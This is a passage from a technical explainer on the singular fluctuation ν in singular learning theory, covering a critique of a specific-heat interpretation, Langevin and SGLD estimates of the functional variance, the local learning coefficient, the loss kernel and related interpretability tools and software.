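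The original DIC did far worse on the network, averaging −35.1. It evaluates the likelihood at the posterior mean of the parameters, and in a singular model the average of several good parameters can be a bad one.

### Is ν a specific heat?

Physicists define the specific heat of a system with energy E as β² times the variance of E. In the usual analogy with Bayesian statistics, the energy is the negative log-likelihood of the whole data set. In the specific-heat paper of December 2025, revised in March 2026, Plummer argues that ν is a specific heat in this sense, equal to half the second derivative of the free energy −log Z at β = 1, where Z is the normalizing constant of the tempered posterior.

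He tested the idea on two models with 200 training points each, at seven values of β from 0.25 to 2. He sampled from the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses gradients to make long moves. One model was a mixture of two Gaussians with true means −1 and 1. His estimate of ν fell smoothly as β rose, and so did the variance of the share of points assigned to one component. The other model was a reduced-rank regression with eight inputs, six outputs and rank 2. The estimate fell together with the variances of the fitted matrix's size and effective rank. The gap between training and generalization error matched 2ν/n within sampling error.

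However, the proof of the identity wrongly sets the sum of the pointwise variances equal to the variance of the sum, which is true only if the covariances add up to zero. In the Gaussian example, the sum of the variances is 1 and the variance of the sum is 1/2, so the identity would make ν 1/4 instead of 1/2. The sign is also wrong. The second derivative of log Z is the total variance, so the second derivative of −log Z is minus the total variance, as Plummer's background section implies. Finally, Plummer multiplies the variance by β²/2 where Watanabe uses β/2, and these agree only at β = 1.

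The experiments don't support the claim either. The mixture's true components are distinct, so the best parameters are two isolated points that differ only by swapping the labels. Near each point the model behaves like a regular model with three parameters, so ν is 3/2 at every temperature. The regression has the same rank as the truth, so it also behaves like a regular model once we ignore the redundant directions, and its ν doesn't change with temperature. The falling curves must reflect the limited sample, the choice of temperature factor, or both. It is also unclear which variance Plummer plotted, because his main text defines the estimate with pointwise variances and his appendix computes it from the variance of the total.

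*Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (Plummer, 2026) corrects the sign and defines heat capacity as the total variance, separately from the WAIC penalty. It still describes ν as the curvature of the free energy, but the new experiments don't test this because they track the WAIC penalty and not the heat capacity.

The thermodynamic interpretation is partly right, because the total variance is a heat capacity. Multiplying it by β² gives a specific heat whose expected limit is λ + β²ν′(β). For a regular model that contains the truth, this limit is d/2, just as each quadratic term in the energy of a classical physical system adds one half to the specific heat (in units of Boltzmann's constant). The specific heat is therefore more directly related to λ than to ν, which enters only through its slope. At high temperature, the slope term vanishes too. Imai (2019), in *Estimating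 Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, proved that β² times the total variance is a consistent estimator of λ when β is proportional to 1/log n.

### Langevin sampling for models with many parameters

Random-walk samplers become too slow for models with very many parameters. Langevin sampling instead modifies gradient descent, the method that already trains neural networks. Each step moves the parameters a little in the direction that raises the posterior density, then adds Gaussian noise:

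new w = w + (δ/2) · gradient of the log posterior + √δ · noise

With a small step size δ and enough steps, the visited parameters are distributed approximately like draws from the posterior. In *A generalization gap estimation for overparameterized models via the Langevin functional variance*, Okuno and Yano (2021) start this process at the trained parameters and compute V from the path. They call the result the Langevin functional variance.

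They also proved that V remains useful when a model has more parameters than data points, a case outside Watanabe's theory, which keeps the number of parameters fixed as n grows. Their theorem covers linear regression with Gaussian inputs and a Gaussian prior equivalent to a ridge penalty of strength α. The gap between Gibbs training and generalization loss, summed over the n points, is

gap = Σᵢ (sᵢ²/n) / (sᵢ²/n + α),

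where the sᵢ are the singular values of the input matrix. The expected V differs from this gap by an amount that shrinks roughly like 1/√n. The rate does not depend on the number of parameters, provided the total variance of the inputs and the overall size of the true coefficients stay bounded. The noise in the outputs need not be Gaussian.

Okuno and Yano also showed that the total variance fails to estimate the gap here. In their simplest test, ten singular values satisfy sᵢ²/n = 1, the rest are zero, and α = 0.1. The gap is 10/1.1 = 9.09, but their formula gives an expected total variance of only about 4.3.

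In the same example, Okuno and Yano's prior tightens as n grows, so its influence never fades. This differs from Watanabe's definition of ν, which uses a fixed prior. With a fixed prior, ten directions would give a gap of 10 in the limit.

### How well the Langevin estimate works

In that simplest test, the Langevin estimate averaged 8.32 at n = 100 and 8.95 at n = 400. When the singular values fell off as 1/i, it averaged 4.34 at n = 800, where the true gap was 4.46. A version of Takeuchi's penalty adapted to such models gave values in the hundreds. When the singular values fell off more slowly, as 1/√i, which violates the theorem's conditions, the estimate was 22.3 at n = 200, where the true gap was 30.0, and 39.4 at n = 800, where the true gap was 43.5. In a timing test with 2,000 parameters, the Langevin version took 5.3 seconds and exact posterior sampling took 18.9 seconds.

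Okuno and Yano then tried networks with one layer of tanh units. Each cell below gives the average Langevin estimate followed by the measured gap for networks with 150 hidden units.

| Inputs | n = 50 | n = 500 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.9 / 5.9 | 9.2 / 8.5 | 10.8 / 10.2 |
| 10 | 5.8 / 12.0 | 17.6 / 19.6 | 21.5 / 24.0 |
| 15 | 7.3 / 15.9 | 26.3 / 31.2 | 32.8 / 31.9 |

The estimate is about right at n = 1,000 but too low by a third to a half at n = 50. Short runs are a likely reason. With 3,000 steps and δ = 10⁻⁵, the noise alone moves each parameter by only about 0.17. The prior's standard deviation at n = 50 is about 4.5, so the runs can't cover the directions that 50 points leave loosely determined. The comparison is also inexact because the gap was measured on the trained network, not on a random draw from the posterior.

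Okuno and Yano added the estimate to the training loss on seven real data sets of 208 to 949 points each, and compared the sum with the tenfold cross-validation loss. Across the data sets, the rank correlation with the cross-validation loss was 0.75 for the sum and −0.75 for the training loss alone. Seven data sets are few, and the sum was higher than the cross-validation loss in six of them. The largest network in any of these tests had 2,550 parameters, and the theorem applies to networks only as far as a linear approximation around the trained parameters holds.

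For larger networks, computing the gradient on all the data at every step is slow, so stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) uses a small random batch. The batch adds extra noise, which can exceed the intended noise. In the Gaussian example, the ratio of the extra noise variance to the intended one is δn²/(4B), where δ is the step size and B is the number of points in the batch. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.1/n, full gradients would make V only 3% too large, but batches of 100 points make the ratio 2.5 and V about 3.6 instead of 1. Cutting the step size a hundredfold brings the error back to about 3%, but the sampler then needs a hundred times as many steps to explore the same region.

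Real networks also have curved valleys and local optima, for which no such formula is available. Hayashi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the practical implementation and convergence of SGLD in neural networks remained open problems.

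## What does it add to the study of how neural networks learn?

Developmental interpretability studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of AI models, lists developmental interpretability as one of the field's six orientations. Researchers in this area mostly track the local learning coefficient (LLC), which is the learning coefficient of the neighbourhood of one trained parameter. The singular fluctuation ν also has a local version, but they have rarely measured it. They have more often used the covariances between the losses on different examples.

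### Sampling around one trained network

Training produces a single parameter vector w*, and nobody can sample the full posterior of a large network. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, sample only the region around w*. Let L_n(w) be the average training loss, where the loss on an example is its negative log-probability. Their local posterior is

local posterior(w) ∝ exp(−nβ L_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

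The first term favours parameters that fit the data. The second is a Gaussian pull towards w*, and a larger γ keeps the draws closer to it. The LLC estimate measures how far the average loss rises when the parameters move away from w*:

LLC estimate = nβ (E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*))

Here E is the average over the local posterior, and Lau and colleagues set β = 1/log n. The local estimate of ν is half of β times the functional variance, computed under the local posterior:

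local ν estimate = (β/2) Σᵢ Var(ℓᵢ(w))

where ℓᵢ(w) is the loss on example i. Suppose a perturbation raises the loss on half of the examples and lowers it by the same amount on the other half. The average loss doesn't change, so the perturbation adds nothing to the LLC estimate, but it does add to the estimate of ν.

The Gaussian model with unknown mean shows the effect of γ. If w* is the sample mean, the Gaussian pull multiplies both estimates by nβ/(nβ + γ), apart from a small term in the estimate of ν. If γ equals nβ, both estimates are half of what they should be.

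Because ν depends on β and λ does not, researchers who change the temperature for practical reasons still estimate the same λ, but a different ν. In the model y = w²x + noise with a million data points, ν is about 0.14 at β = 1/log n ≈ 0.072, compared with 0.173 at β = 1. Draws collected for an LLC estimate therefore give a different ν from the one that determines the generalization gap in ordinary Bayesian inference, and nobody knows how large the difference is for a large network.

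The LLC estimator also has better theoretical and experimental support. Lau and colleagues compared its estimates with exact values in deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters and found close agreement. They conjecture, but have not proved, that the Gaussian pull gives the same coefficient as a strict boundary around w* for suitable γ. They also note that it is unclear whether relatively finite variance holds for real data. Without it, a finite ν may not exist.

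### A local estimator of ν

Edmund Lau, Daniel Murfet and Susan Wei posted the first version of the paper in August 2023, under a title that began *Quantifying Degeneracy*. That version defined the local singular fluctuation alongside the LLC and gave an algorithm for each.

The local ν should be lower in a wide valley of the loss, where small changes to the parameters should have less effect on individual predictions. But an estimate made during training is hard to interpret, because the theory assumes that w* is a local minimum of the expected loss, and a network that is still training usually isn't at one. The sampler can then drift downhill to parameters with a lower loss. When this happens, the LLC estimate may turn negative, which is a sign of the problem. The estimate of ν is a sum of variances, so it can't turn negative and still looks plausible.

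The computation required is another obstacle to estimating ν. The stochastic-gradient Langevin sampler (SGLD) computes the loss on a small random batch at each step. Lau and colleagues reuse those batch losses to estimate the LLC, since the average loss on a random batch is an unbiased estimate of L_n(w). This doesn't work for ν, which requires the loss on the same example under many different draws of w. The 2023 paper had no mini-batch estimator for ν. A researcher could reduce the computation by using a fixed random subset of examples and scaling up the sum.

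The three authors left the main application, detecting phase transitions in training, to future work. A phase transition here is a relatively sudden change in the kind of solution a network has found. Later work did pursue this, but with the LLC. Lau and colleagues cite one study that tracked the training loss and the LLC in a toy network, and another that used the LLC to detect stages in how small language models learn to use their context. Their own paper also shifted toward the LLC. Zach Furman and George Wang joined as authors, and the published version, *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2025), mentions only the LLC in its abstract and doesn't discuss ν in its main text.

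In May 2024, on the podcast episode *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, the host Daniel Filan asked Murfet why anyone should care about ν. Murfet first gave Watanabe's reason, that ν helps determine the gap between the error on new data, which nobody can observe, and an error that we can compute from the sample. He added that ν is related to the covariance matrix of the losses on different examples, which describes how strongly each example influences the posterior. He thought this matrix could reveal finer structure than the LLC does.

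Murfet also called ν "much less understood" than the learning coefficient. Mathematicians have no bounds on it comparable to those for λ, and nobody had shown that Langevin estimates of it are accurate, because so few exact values are known to compare them with. He said his group was only starting to use ν.

### The loss kernel

The covariance matrix became the subject of a paper the following year. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, define the loss kernel of two examples z and z′ as

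K(z, z′) = Cov(ℓ(z; w), ℓ(z′; w))

where w varies over the local posterior. A large positive value means that the same changes to the network help or harm its predictions on both examples. The diagonal entry K(z, z) is the variance of the loss on a single example. Adding up the diagonal over the training set gives the functional variance, so β/2 times this sum is the local estimate of ν. The off-diagonal entries are the covariances that separate the functional variance from the total variance.

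Adam and colleagues first tested the kernel on a two-layer transformer that had learned both addition and division modulo 97. They had proved that if two tasks use entirely separate weights, the covariance between an example of one and an example of the other is zero. They computed the kernel for 10,000 inputs, half from each task. Covariances between tasks were close to zero, while those within a task were much larger. They then mapped the inputs with UMAP, which places similar items close together. Addition and division formed two clusters, with a small third cluster for divisions of zero.

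The test shows that the kernel can recover a known division between tasks, but the set-up made this easier. Each task had its own vocabulary, so some of the weights that handle input tokens were separate from the start. The researchers also did not know whether the rest of the network used separate weights for the two tasks.

The larger experiment used Inception-v1, an image classifier, and 10,000 validation images from the ImageNet collection. Adam and colleagues divided each covariance by the two standard deviations to get a correlation, then mapped the images with UMAP. Animals separated from objects, with fruit and vegetables in between. Among the animals, dogs, primates, birds and insects had their own regions. To check this numerically, they compared each image's label with those of its 30 nearest neighbours, using WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a hierarchy. Neighbours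 shared a category more often than expected by chance, especially when the image had a very specific label.

They also made maps at several points in training:

| Training step | Structure in the map |
|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none |
| 710 | Animals begin to separate from objects |
| 1,388 | Dogs form a cluster |
| 3,290 | Many smaller groups separate |
| 5,298 | The structure is fully formed |

This progression from broad to fine categories is the kind of result that researchers in developmental interpretability look for. However, it doesn't show whether ν rose or fell, because the maps use correlations. Computing correlations involves dividing by the standard deviations, which sets every diagonal entry to 1 and removes the variances that make up ν.

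In another experiment, which did use the variances, Adam and colleagues gave 1,000 random training images the wrong labels and trained the classifier until it converged. The network had to memorize these images to fit them. The average variance of the loss was 2.138 for the mislabelled images and 1.112 for the others. Ranking images by variance separated the two groups well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.958, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

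This is good evidence that the individual terms of the functional variance contain useful information, but little of it would be visible in the total. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so the extra variance from 1,000 mislabelled images would raise the total by less than 0.1%, and a researcher who tracked only ν would miss them.

### How far the results depend on the settings

These variances are hard to turn into a meaningful value of ν. The ImageNet experiments set nβ to 20, which makes β about 0.000016, whereas ordinary Bayesian inference has β = 1. If 1.112 is typical of the whole training set, the local estimate of ν is 20/2 × 1.112, or about 11. This estimate applies to one very high temperature and one choice of γ, and no theory gives a value to compare it with. The formulas that link ν to prediction error also require the variance at each point to be close to zero,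 but here it is above 1.

The LLC and ν also depend on the strength of the Gaussian pull, γ. In a direction where the average loss has curvature h, both keep roughly a fraction nβh/(nβh + γ) of their normal contribution in a regular model. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives an equivalent formula for the LLC. In the main ImageNet experiment γ was 4,000, so the data outweighed the Gaussian pull only where the curvature exceeded 200. In flatter directions the draws mostly follow the Gaussian, and the covariance of two losses is then, to first order, the inner product of their gradients divided by γ. Comparing the results with plain gradient similarity would show how much the sampling adds.

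Adam and colleagues examined the effect of γ. An image's neighbours tended to share its colours at γ = 100 and its category at higher values. The kernels became similar to one another between γ = 900 and γ = 1,500, which suggests that the map of categories does not depend on one exact setting. But this stability may only mean that a larger γ rescales the kernel without changing its pattern once the Gaussian dominates, so it does not show that the local posterior has a natural size.

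They also found that they could recover the labels of the inputs perfectly after ten sampling steps on an untrained network. This is an artefact of noise in the final layer, which raises or lowers the loss on all examples with the same label together, whether or not the network has learned anything. They therefore removed links between images with the same label before drawing the ImageNet maps.

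Researchers outside the group have criticized the method on similar grounds. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls the Gaussian pull in LLC estimation "ad-hoc" and notes that the sampler needs many passes through the data to settle. It instead measures the volume of the region where a network's outputs stay nearly the same, which requires few samples and no local minimum.

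Ji and colleagues found a more serious problem in Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters. With the standard pull, the sampler moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. When the pull was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the draws reflected only the Gaussian. Ji and colleagues therefore restrict the draws explicitly to a region where the predictions hold. They also replace the training loss with the divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions, which makes every checkpoint an exact minimum. This replacement works for the LLC, but it would change what ν measures, because ν concerns the losses on real data.

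The loss kernel also takes a lot of computation. The ImageNet run used 15 sampling chains with 500 draws each, and every draw required the loss on all 10,000 images, for a total of 75 million evaluations. It took three hours on four A100 graphics processors. Adam and colleagues point out that this only has to be done once for a given network, but a study of training has to repeat it at every checkpoint.

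### Influence functions, susceptibilities and gradient descent

Two other tools, the Bayesian influence function and the loss kernel, use covariances under the local posterior. A Bayesian influence function measures how the average of some quantity would change if one training example counted slightly more. When the quantity is the loss on another example, the influence is minus the loss kernel of the two examples. Influence functions are meant to trace a model's behaviour back to its training data, whereas Adam and colleagues use the kernel to map how a model groups its inputs.

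A susceptibility measures how one part of a network responds to a small change in the training data. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) let only the weights of one component, such as an attention head, vary and record the rise in the average loss. The component's susceptibility to a token is the negative of the covariance between this rise and the difference between the token's loss and the average loss.

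Both tools face the objection that networks learn by gradient descent, not by sampling from a posterior. Murfet acknowledged in the interview with Filan that no rigorous argument connects the stages of Bayesian learning, which occur as the amount of data grows, to the stages of training. Measuring the region around a trained network's weights does not require this connection, which partly answers the objection. The local posterior can serve as a way of perturbing the weights, however training found them. The connection does matter when researchers use the theory to predict what training will do.

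Wang and Murfet describe the connection as a hypothesis with some support, and they tested its predictions. In a language model with three million parameters, they used susceptibilities to find the training tokens most closely tied to the induction circuit, a mechanism that continues patterns from earlier in the text. When they trained new models with ordinary methods, giving those tokens more weight made the circuit form earlier, and giving them less delayed or prevented it. In a second experiment, models could classify strings of brackets with either of two algorithms. Reweighting the data to raise the LLC of one algorithm relative to the other changed how many models learned each.

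These interventions are stronger evidence than a map, because the researchers used the covariances to predict the effect of a change before making it. They support using posterior covariances to study gradient descent, but they do not test ν. The result that training and generalization error differ by 2ν/n applies to predictions from a posterior, and the gap for a single trained network need not be the same.

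### Software and recent measurements

*DevInterp*, the standard software library for this research, reflects the same priorities. Version 2.0, by Snell, Wind and colleagues (2026), has functions for the LLC, susceptibilities and Bayesian influence functions, but none for ν. However, it stores the loss on every token for every draw, so users can compute the variances afterwards. The documentation warns that all the sampling is sensitive to its settings.

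With a language model, the user also has to decide what counts as a data point. The theory assumes that data points are independent, but tokens in the same passage depend on each other. If each passage is one data point, the user should add up its token losses before taking the variance. Adding up the variances of the individual tokens would leave out the covariances between them and could give a very different number.

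The closest work from 2026 tracks quantities other than ν during training. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) estimates the LLC from fluctuations in the loss, on which ν is also based. It covers five small networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, from initialization to epoch 100. Ji and colleagues measured the curvature around all 144 components of Pythia-1B at 154 checkpoints and compared it with how much removing each component affected performance on a bracket-matching task. Changes in curvature and changes in effect had a median partial rank correlation of 0.51, although much of this came from a trend across the whole model. Plummer estimated ν, but across temperatures in small statistical models rather than during the training of a network.
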